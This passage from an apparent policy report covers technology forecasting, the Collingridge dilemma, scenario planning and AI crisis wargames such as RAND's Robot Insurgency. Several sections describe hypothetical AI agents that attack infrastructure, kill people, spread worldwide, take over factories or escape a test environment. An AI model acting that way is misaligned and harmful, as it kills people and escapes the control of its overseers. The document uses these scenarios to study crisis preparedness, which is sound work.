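These problems also weaken the evidence from Albright and Wise. The 45 per cent score would mean more if a group of ordinary engineers had judged the same hundred innovations in 1967.

### Bombs and borders

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoided several of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The groups were small (13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and participants spent only about a minute on each country.

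The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The last column of the table is calculated from how often changes occurred.

| Question | Specialists | Others | Always answering "no change" |
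|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries would declare nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Which borders would change | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists were better than other well-educated people at identifying the countries that went on to test weapons, and they raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a probability above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, and errors in those forecasts grew with time two and a half times as fast as errors in the nuclear forecasts. A likely reason is that a bomb programme needs years of work at large facilities, which specialists can follow, whereas a border can move after a sudden war.

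Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so they warn against drawing broad conclusions. They also show that a good score proves little about someone's ability to forecast rare disasters. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent, while the other forecasters put it at 13 per cent. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but the same reasoning would have scored worse if one had broken out before 2007. Scores for forecasts of step risk have the same limitation.

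### AI forecasts that have come due

Many forecasts of AI progress have turned out too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute wrote that recent test results suggest the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

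*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress in 2025 than occurred. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and includes many specific predictions. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable quantities progressed in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario places in April 2027 would happen around May 2028. But METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that progress there has sped up since October 2025, so the 65 per cent figure may already be too low.

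The people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* graded their own predictions, and graders can differ widely. The futurist Ray Kurzweil judged 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 correct, while the programmer Dan Luu, who graded a different selection, gave him 7 per cent. *AI 2027* is easier to check because it includes numbers. It predicted that coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82 per cent in September 2025.

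The benchmark behind that apparent near miss was faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that more than half had tests that rejected correct solutions. An accurate forecast of a score can therefore reveal little about the ability the score was meant to measure.

The 65 per cent figure also combines errors in opposite directions. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario but AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind, mostly because the graders had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

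Forecasts of general AI have moved in both directions too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2031 at the end of 2024, then rose to about 2033 by early 2026 and stood at October 2032 in July. The later dates since 2024 are compatible with AI beating expectations in mathematics, because the Metaculus question also requires the system to assemble a model car, and an olympiad medal is weak evidence that it can.

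### How forecasts can be too high and too low

Extending the same trend often works for one technology and fails for another. AT&T expected too much of the Picturephone, and in the early 1980s it reportedly received an estimate that the United States would have only 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000. The actual number was more than 100 million. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* notes that the success of mobile phones surprised even some of their promoters.

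Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects driverless buses to work by 2035 and to be common two years later. If they work by 2027 but take ten years to spread, the forecast of common use in 2037 will be right, even though the forecaster was wrong by eight years about each step. A council that relied on the forecast would have had the right date for most job losses but no rules ready for the first accidents.

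The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the evidence does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. It interprets the later date as including the time companies need to adopt the technology. However, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The two questions describe almost the same capability, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how respondents reacted to the wording.

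### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to see a technology's effects is risky because of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It can be set out as follows:

1. While a technology is new, people can change it fairly cheaply.
2. At that stage, they know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it.
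3. They learn about those effects once the technology is widely used.
4. By then, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.
5. So people can control a technology easily only when they do not know what needs controlling.

The first premise holds only if somebody can make the change, which is doubtful when several competitors are developing the same technology.

Leaded petrol, one of Collingridge's own cases, counts against the second premise. Lead was a known poison when American companies began adding it to petrol in 1923, and several refinery workers soon died. Doctors warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. Sales resumed anyway, and the United States did not begin to phase out lead until the 1970s. People knew enough to justify caution in 1925, but the government wanted proof of harm before it would act, and the industry wanted to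 sell the product.

The third premise is sometimes too optimistic. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, even though billions of people use it. Widespread use can even make a technology's effects harder to measure, because few comparable non-users remain.

Entrenchment can also be weaker than the fourth premise implies. Manufacturers had used CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, in refrigerators and aerosols for decades when governments agreed in 1987 to limit them. Rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Residents of a city built around cars can't simply buy a substitute for it. The dilemma is therefore common but not inevitable, and it is hardest to escape when harm appears only at scale and no replacement exists.

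Collingridge recommended watching for mistakes and choosing options that are cheap and quick to change, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. For example, a power station that takes ten years to build requires a forecast of electricity demand ten years ahead, while smaller stations that take two years let planners adjust as they go. Tetlock's results support this advice, since forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they reached.

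An AI company follows the same approach if it first releases a model to a few users and runs it only on its own computers, because it can then withdraw the model. It cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Even a model it controls may become hard to withdraw once hospitals rely on it. Correctable options can also cost more, so a company that chooses them may lose customers to a less careful competitor. The approach also fails if the first mistake is irreversible, as do Popper's piecemeal reforms.

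### Planning without a date

In a review that RAND published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues ask how governments should use AI forecasts that they cannot fully trust. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it. They distinguish a capability's first appearance, which may be only inside a company, from its wide deployment and from its effects on society.

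The review rates the evidence on growth in computing power, on investment and on the general shift towards earlier forecast dates as highly robust, and forecasts of specific years and economic effects as weak. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate it has been. The high rating for the shift in dates may be too generous, because forecasters read one another's work, which the review warns can lead them to make the same mistakes.

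The review's account of AI capabilities was soon out of date. It says the best models remained well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared that tier saturated.

Sarma and colleagues therefore advise officials to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a single date. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They also recommend conditional forecasts, since a 20 per cent chance of some event is of little use to a minister who does not know how her decision would change it.

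Forecasts can change the events they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast computer chips improved and became a target that chipmakers planned around. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) warns that forecasts can become self-fulfilling by influencing governments and markets. A widely believed forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 could lead investors to fund a race that brings it closer. Officials who prepare for several futures at least avoid endorsing one date.

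When to act depends on the danger. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to take effect as soon as a dangerous capability exists, even if only one company has it. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments have to set up the funds and offices beforehand. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

The review is less clear about what should trigger a change of plan. It proposes explicit thresholds, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. But it also warns against automatic tripwires, because AI has passed many striking milestones without much change in policy, and officials cannot know in advance what response each one will need. A reasonable compromise would be a threshold that requires officials to meet and publish a decision within a month, but leaves the content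 of that decision to them.

Knowing the direction of change can be enough to justify preparing now. In 2016 the US Geological Survey put the chance of a major earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2043 at 72 per cent. Nobody can predict the year, but San Francisco already requires owners of many older apartment buildings to strengthen weak ground floors, which is useful whenever an earthquake comes.

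The town that expects driverless buses could reason in a similar way. Suppose that keeping a retraining scheme ready costs £1 million a year, and that having none when the buses arrive would cost £10 million. The scheme is then worth paying for in any year when the chance of arrival is above 10 per cent. If one analyst puts that chance at 15 per cent and another at 40, both estimates justify funding the scheme, even though the analysts disagree about the likely date. If the scheme takes two years to set up, the council needs to estimate the chance of arrival two years from now.

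If the estimates range from 2 to 30 per cent, the council cannot base its decision on them alone. It could still do the cheapest work, such as deciding who would qualify for retraining, and put off the expensive part. It can plan this way because it knows roughly how driverless buses would affect drivers. A government preparing for superintelligence knows much less about which workers, industries or institutions will need help, and it would not learn this from a better estimate of the arrival date.

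## Scenarios and exercises: rehearsing decisions before they are needed

Officials who cannot forecast which institutions will need help can still check how a plan would fare in several different futures. Scenario planning is a method for doing this. Planners usually build a set of scenarios in four steps:

1. They list the driving forces, meaning the developments outside their control that will shape the outcome.
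2. They pick out the critical uncertainties, which are the forces that matter most and could plausibly go different ways.
3. They combine different outcomes of these uncertainties into a few contrasting worlds and explain how each could come about.
4. They test their plan in every world and change the parts that fail.

A town council that expects driverless buses might list its drivers' ages, the price of sensors, safety law and the number of software suppliers. It can already work out how many drivers will retire, but not when regulators will approve the buses or whether it will have a choice of supplier, so it builds four scenarios from those two uncertainties. It plans to sign a ten-year contract with one supplier now and open a retraining fund in five years.

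| Approval | Suppliers | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Within two years | One | The contract protects the council from price rises, but drivers lose their jobs about three years before the fund opens |
| Within two years | Several | Drivers again wait for the fund, and the council is tied to one supplier while others cut their prices |
| After ten years | One | The contract expires just as the buses arrive, and the supplier can charge what it likes |
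| After ten years | Several | The council has paid for a contract it could never use |

Some part of the plan fails in every world. The council could fix much of it without deciding which world is most likely, by starting the contract and the fund on the day of approval instead of on fixed dates. But the test's results depend on which uncertainties the council chose. If it had focused on whether passengers would trust the buses, it would have built different worlds and found different faults.

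### Shell and the oil shock

Royal Dutch Shell's work before the oil shock of 1973 is the best-known example of scenario planning. Pierre Wack, a French planner at the company's London office, began with developments he thought almost certain. Demand for oil was growing quickly, American production had peaked, and importing countries would increasingly depend on the Middle East. He then asked what each exporting country would want. Saudi Arabia had a small population and would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to keep raising production to meet importers' demand.

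Most of Shell's managers expected plentiful, cheap oil to continue. In 1972 Wack showed them what this would require, including huge finds in new regions and exporters willing to drain their reserves as fast as customers wanted. He called these conditions miracles. His other scenarios described a supply crisis and sharply higher prices. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States. By January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

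The usual story is that Shell then adapted faster than its rivals, for example by slowing refinery construction. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) repeats this story and says that scenario planning helped Shell to "significantly outperform others in the sector".

The evidence for this is thin. Much of it comes from Shell's own planners, and Wack admitted that his first scenarios, from 1971, had little effect on managers' decisions. Shell also owned less Middle Eastern oil than several of its rivals, so it had less to lose when governments there took over the oilfields. Despite the scenarios, it made expensive mistakes, such as buying half of Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business around the time of the shock. The business's customers soon cancelled their orders. Wack's reasoning about Saudi Arabia was impressive, but one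 company's experience of one shock is not enough to judge the value of his method.

### Experiments with scenarios

Controlled studies can separate the effect of a method from a company's luck, although they test much smaller decisions. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf gave graduate management students a business decision. Those who used scenario planning showed less framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. A manager with this bias might approve a factory with a 70 per cent chance of success but reject one with a 30 per cent chance of failure. Scenario planning also improved decision quality as measured by a questionnaire, which is weaker evidence than a decision that turns out well.

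In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked freight transport planners to judge infrastructure investments before and after considering them in scenarios. The planners judged an investment more favourably if it would be useful in the scenario they had just studied, and less favourably if it would not. Using scenarios did not reliably make them more or less confident. After considering several scenarios, they tended to favour more flexible investments.

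This result supports using several scenarios, since a single one shifts people's judgement towards the future it describes. A ministry that studied only a scenario of mass unemployment would probably favour retraining whether or not mass unemployment was likely. Neither study followed the decisions for years to find out whether they were right.

Scenarios can also make people worse at estimating probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that experts who imagined several possible futures in detail often gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, even though only one of those futures could happen. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Planners therefore have good reason to use scenarios for testing plans and to estimate probabilities separately.

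### Five British scenarios for AI in 2030

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, applied scenario planning to AI around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Even two outcomes for each would produce 32 possible worlds. The office described five scenarios and stressed that they were not predictions.

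| Scenario | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Highly capable open-source models spread, bringing large benefits but also accidents and misuse |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Businesses automate widely with specialised systems, and unemployment and public anger grow |
| AI "Wild West" | Many companies and states run moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle to control misuse |
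| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company releases a system that seems able to do almost any intellectual task, and nobody is sure it is safe |
| AI disappoints | Progress slows and companies struggle to put AI to good use |

A large retraining programme would be essential in the second scenario and mostly wasted in the fifth. Independent testing of new models would be useful in all of them, although it would reveal fewer risks if AI advanced less than expected. A minister with a limited budget could therefore fund the testing first.

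The fifth scenario looks much less plausible in late 2026 than it did in 2023, after three years in which AI beat many expectations. It is still useful, because a plan that relies on taxing AI companies should be able to survive a collapse in their profits. The more serious weakness of the set is that it omits 27 combinations, so a plan that passed all five tests could still fail if the future resembles one of those.

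### RAND's "Day After" exercises

A tabletop exercise makes people decide while information is incomplete and colleagues disagree, whereas a written scenario lets planners take their time. RAND developed its "Day After" exercises in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. In the original three-step format, players acting as senior officials first advised the president on a future crisis, then faced a worse stage of it. Finally, they returned to the present and discussed how the government could prevent the crisis or prepare for it.

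RAND has adapted this format for crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can. It calls the series Infinite Potential. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario named Robot Insurgency, which took place over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. A facilitator played the US national security adviser, and the players were members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on security. The exercise proceeded as follows:

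1. An expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack 12 to 18 months in the future. It has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible.
2. The players discuss who did it, how to respond and how to prevent further attacks.
3. The story moves forward a week. The government has learned that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. They have spread around the world and are taking over factories.
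4. The players advise the president again and reconsider their earlier advice. In some Infinite Potential games, they also discuss what people could have done before the crisis.

During the game, notetakers record what the players argue about and what they wish they had. Analysts then compare the notes from different runs and list the questions that decided the players' advice, the capabilities they lacked and the plans somebody should have written.

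In the Robot Insurgency runs, most of the players' advice depended on who was behind the attack. Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for fighting around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

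The players also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but did not know which ones those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies owned most of the equipment. When the players tried to decide what to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which did not show which systems were most vulnerable.

### The later games

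By October 2025, RAND had run 52 games with nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. The games took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per game if each lasted two hours. The number of games has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

RAND published several overlapping reports on the games. One covers 26 games about crises in which people might lose technical control. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts (2026) also covers 26 games. Separate reports cover the Societal Warfare games, which are about domestic conflict (*Infinite Potential*, 2026), and the European games.

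| Subject | Games | Dates | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and related crises | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, Remote Control |
| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |
| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |
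| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games played in Europe or set there |

Adding up these numbers would be a mistake, because some reports share scenarios and may count the same games.

In almost all the economic games, former officials, business leaders, researchers and people from civil society warned that AI could displace workers faster than unemployment offices and retraining schemes could respond. They also worried about tax revenue. If national income grew by 10 per cent while the share going to wages fell from 60 to 50 per cent, total wages would fall by about 8 per cent. A government that relied on taxing wages would then have less money just as more people needed help. The report recommends that legislators approve emergency payments in advance, to begin once job losses cross a threshold, and that governments test ideas such as a shorter working week before a crisis.

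In the Societal Warfare games, China used online campaigns to stir up anger in the United States about AI and jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to choose a response. Local officials could face the trouble first, without good information from Washington. Players thought the campaigns would work mainly because many people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were persuasive.

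European governments have tried the method too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis involving AI.

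### What can be checked after a game

Some findings from these games are more reliable than others. Games are good at exposing missing powers, unclear ownership and slow procedures because people can confirm these gaps without believing in the scenario. If no player knows who can order a data centre to shut down, for example, lawyers can check afterwards whether anyone has that power. If an official does, the players' ignorance of it is a different problem that is also worth fixing. Harding and Dickson's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* reports a similar result from cyberattack games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where policymakers turned out to have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict.

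The warning about unemployment offices is harder to confirm. Well-informed people gave it, but a game in which AI causes an economic crisis was bound to make them think about job losses. Hearing the same worry in 26 such games adds little evidence that it will come true. The Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) describes games as "a moment in time with a small sample of the population".

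Even people who run games can claim too much for them. Natalia Zwarts and Ondrej Palicka of RAND Europe, writing in The Conversation, say that games do not predict the future. They describe one in which players chose between strict, moderate and minimal regulation of AI in health care, usually agreeing within minutes. They conclude from the results that regulation has to adapt to new risks, but the game could show only that these players preferred adaptable rules. Quick agreement may also mean that nobody in the room represented a company that would lose money or a patient harmed by the software.

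### Two games about rivalry

Infinite Potential games follow a prepared story whatever the players first decide, but in Intelligence Rising those decisions determine what happens next. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing Intelligence Rising in the late 2010s. Two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to allocate its research effort on a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. The facilitator then works out the combined results. The game tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

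Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Races between the teams tended to be destabilising. International agreements often emerged but were hard to keep, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of the game. These findings come from a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators, who also helped develop it, so they are expert impressions rather than a count of what happened in each game.

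Tsunami concentrates on governments. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) explains that players act as national leaders who are developing AGI and introducing it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The game therefore covers both the race to AGI and a later part of the transition. Winning the race may solve a government's main problem in Intelligence Rising, but in Tsunami the government must still deal with AGI's effects on its society. Intelligence Rising gives companies their own players, which makes it more useful for exploring how a company might defy or bargain with its government.

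### Who writes the story

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gave the game Intelligence Rising too much credit by reporting that it "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. The game's designers built it to resemble a race between four or more powerful rivals, and one of their stated aims was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who raced badly may have learned something valuable about racing, but their play is not independent evidence that the real world is in such a race.

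Smith and colleagues' scenario has the same limitation. Players who prepared for war with China after the first briefing learned an hour later that an AI was responsible, and the lesson seemed to be that officials should not blame China too soon. The designers could just as easily have made China guilty, and players might then have concluded that waiting was dangerous. A simple precaution is to write both endings and toss a coin to choose one after the players have given their first advice.

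Organisers can also interfere during an exercise. In Millennium Challenge, an expensive American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers brought the ships back and restricted what he could do, and he stepped down in protest. They had reason to continue because thousands of troops still had to train, but the rest of the exercise could not test whether the American plan would survive a clever opponent.

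The choice of players also matters. Across the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. One run had a single official among 12 players, and another had only officials. RAND invited many of the players because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, and other invitees recommended some. A real committee would include people who had never thought about rogue AI and doubted that it existed, and they might take much longer to accept the second briefing.

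### Rehearsing escalation

An exercise can also teach people to escalate. Girven describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and an American company claims to have built it already. Six groups played it, and Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players who believed the first to build AGI would gain a large advantage favoured more aggressive responses. If officials rehearse this scenario many times, they may start to treat the advantage as a fact, although nobody knows whether it exists.

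Other games suggest that misplaced confidence is a particular danger. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) used wargames to study crises between nuclear powers. Players who were too confident in their ability to hack the other side's nuclear systems had a stronger incentive to attack its weapons. Fear that their own systems were vulnerable also encouraged players to automate decisions or hand them to junior commanders in advance, which could lead to an accidental launch.

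The political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that officials and experts were usually very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Rehearsing a terrible option can make people less willing to choose it. But nobody dies in a game, so players' boldness or restraint doesn't reliably predict what they would do in a real crisis.

A rival may also mistake a rehearsal for the real thing. In November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for launching nuclear weapons in an exercise named Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. An American exercise about seizing a lead in AI would probably worry China less than a nuclear exercise. The United States could still reduce the danger by inviting Chinese experts to some games, especially those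 about rogue AI.

### AI companies prepare for a backlash

AI companies hold exercises of their own. On 9 October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, which might come from a criminal using available models or from AI agents that escaped a company's test environment. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

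OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said it did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Some security specialists doubt the worst case. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, who called Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

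The reported planning is partly political. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would try to shut AI down quickly but would struggle because so much of the economy depends on building data centres and so many capable models are already free to download. The companies are mainly trying to educate members of Congress. They know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster, which is the kind of opportunity Kingdon described.

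Companies can properly prepare legislative proposals, and they know things about their systems that legislators need to know. But a company that helps to cause a disaster should not be the only one with a draft law ready. Company exercises would also be more useful to the public if they tested practical questions, such as which employee can shut a model down at night and whom she should call in government. Curi mentions a proposal for a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, which has support in both parties, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. RAND's players had a similar difficulty with infected machines. Companies and government could run a joint exercise to find out which systems can actually be stopped.

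### Hurricane Pam

Disasters rarely follow an exercise soon enough to test it, but one did in New Orleans. In July 2004, around 300 local, state and federal officials met in Baton Rouge for about a week to plan for an imaginary storm named Hurricane Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. In the scenario, a slow, powerful hurricane pushed water over the levees, flooded New Orleans 10 to 20 feet deep and killed more than 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later, on 29 August 2005, and flooded about 80 per cent of the city.

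The exercise was very good at identifying the problems to solve. It correctly anticipated a flooded city, tens of thousands of stranded people and local services that could not cope. It was less accurate about the details. In Pam, water mostly flowed over the levees, whereas in Katrina many levees and floodwalls broke. Its forecast of deaths was badly wrong. Well over a thousand people died in Louisiana, but this was a small fraction of Pam's figure, largely because far more people left in time than the planners had assumed.

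Some of the solutions from the Pam exercise worked. Officials had planned for boats to take people from rooftops to the nearest dry ground and go straight back for others, and rescuers did this on a large scale after Katrina. Medical staff also used the exercise's plan for temporary treatment centres, including one at the state university in Baton Rouge. The evacuation by road went better than in earlier storms, but this owed little to Pam. Louisiana had redesigned its traffic plan after long jams during a real storm, Hurricane Ivan, in September 2004.

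Transport for people without cars was the worst failure. It was well known that perhaps 100,000 residents of New Orleans had no car, and the rescue plan needed buses to collect people whom boats had brought to dry ground. In April 2005 a new state emergency plan made Louisiana's transport department responsible for evacuating people, but the department's secretary later told Senate investigators that it had made no preparations to do so. After the storm, thousands of people waited for days on motorway bridges, at the Superdome stadium and at the convention centre. The buses FEMA had promised did not arrive in large numbers until two or three days after the storm hit.

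Work on the gaps had also been slow. FEMA delayed follow-up workshops for lack of money, and the plan that came out of the exercise was still a draft when Katrina arrived. The thirteen months between the exercise and the hurricane were long enough to sign contracts with bus companies, but engineers would have needed years to repair the levees.

The number of lives the exercise saved is hard to estimate, because Coast Guard crews and volunteers with boats would have rescued people without it, though perhaps less efficiently. The failure to provide buses is easier to judge. Officials had identified the need a year earlier and named the transport department to meet it, but nobody checked whether the department had found drivers. If someone had phoned the department in June 2005 and asked for 500 buses, as a second, much smaller exercise, the call would have exposed the problem before the hurricane.

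## Planning for futures that cannot be predicted

The officials who planned for Hurricane Pam knew that a strong hurricane would hit New Orleans sooner or later, and roughly what it would do. Many governments plan for every kind of emergency this way, an approach known as "predict then act". They estimate how likely each emergency is and how much damage it would cause, rank them, and prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach suits AI badly because experts' estimates differ so widely.

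Suppose an AI accident could kill a million people. An expert who puts the chance at 1 in 100 a year expects an average of 10,000 deaths a year, enough to put the risk near the top of a government's list. Another who puts it at 1 in 100,000 expects an average of ten. Records of past accidents can't show which expert is right. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment avoids such disputes by leaving out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year, so it may omit the dangers people understand least. Even when a government correctly ranks a type of disaster first, it can prepare for the wrong version, as the UK did when it planned for pandemic influenza before COVID-19.

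The alternative is to "monitor and adapt". Planners choose first steps that would be tolerable in many futures, decide what to watch, and agree in advance how they will change course. For example, the Environment Agency's 2012 plan for flooding on the Thames sets out which defences to raise in which order and when to review the measurements, rather than relying on a single forecast of sea level. After a review in 2023, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising London's riverside defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Engineers can watch before acting because the sea rises slowly and tide gauges measure it well, whereas people watching AI have less time and much poorer ways of measuring it.

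### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a method for this kind of planning at RAND, called robust decision making. A robust plan does reasonably well compared with its alternatives in a wide range of futures, and by the standards of people who want different things. Planners look for one as follows:

1. They propose a plan, and list the uncertainties that could affect it and the standards by which people would judge the result.
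2. A computer simulates the plan in hundreds to millions of different futures.
3. They search the results for futures in which the plan does much worse than an alternative would have done.
4. They revise the plan to deal with those failures, often by adding a rule for changing course, and test it again.
5. When further changes stop helping, they choose signposts, meaning observations that would show the plan needs to change. They also describe the futures in which it would still fail, so that decision-makers know what they are betting on.

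Planners use the computer mainly to look for counterexamples to a plan, which people who like the plan tend to overlook. Ordinary scenario planning has the same purpose but uses only a few futures.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. None of the fixed policies they tested was robust, whether it stayed on the present course or made a crash effort to cut pollution. The most promising plan set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to meet them, but eased off if the cost passed a limit. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) call such a limit a "safety valve" in *Shaping the Future*. The simulation was too simple to support real policy, and Lempert and colleagues made no recommendations from it.

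The method compares plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan would have been in the same future. When the results are costs:

regret = cost of the plan in that future − cost of the cheapest plan in that future

Suppose a government is preparing for job losses from AI. It thinks that slow change is most likely but that steady or sudden change is also possible. The table shows invented costs in billions of pounds, including the harm to workers, with the regret in brackets.

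| Plan | Slow change | Steady change | Sudden change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep existing benefits | 1 (0) | 9 (2) | 30 (18) | 18 |
| Start large-scale retraining now | 10 (9) | 7 (0) | 12 (0) | 9 |
| Set up a small fund that grows if job losses pass a threshold | 3 (2) | 8 (1) | 15 (3) | 3 |

Keeping existing benefits is the best plan for the most likely future, but it would be disastrous if change were sudden. The small fund is the robust choice because it is never more than £3 billion worse than the best plan, although it is not the best in any of the three futures.

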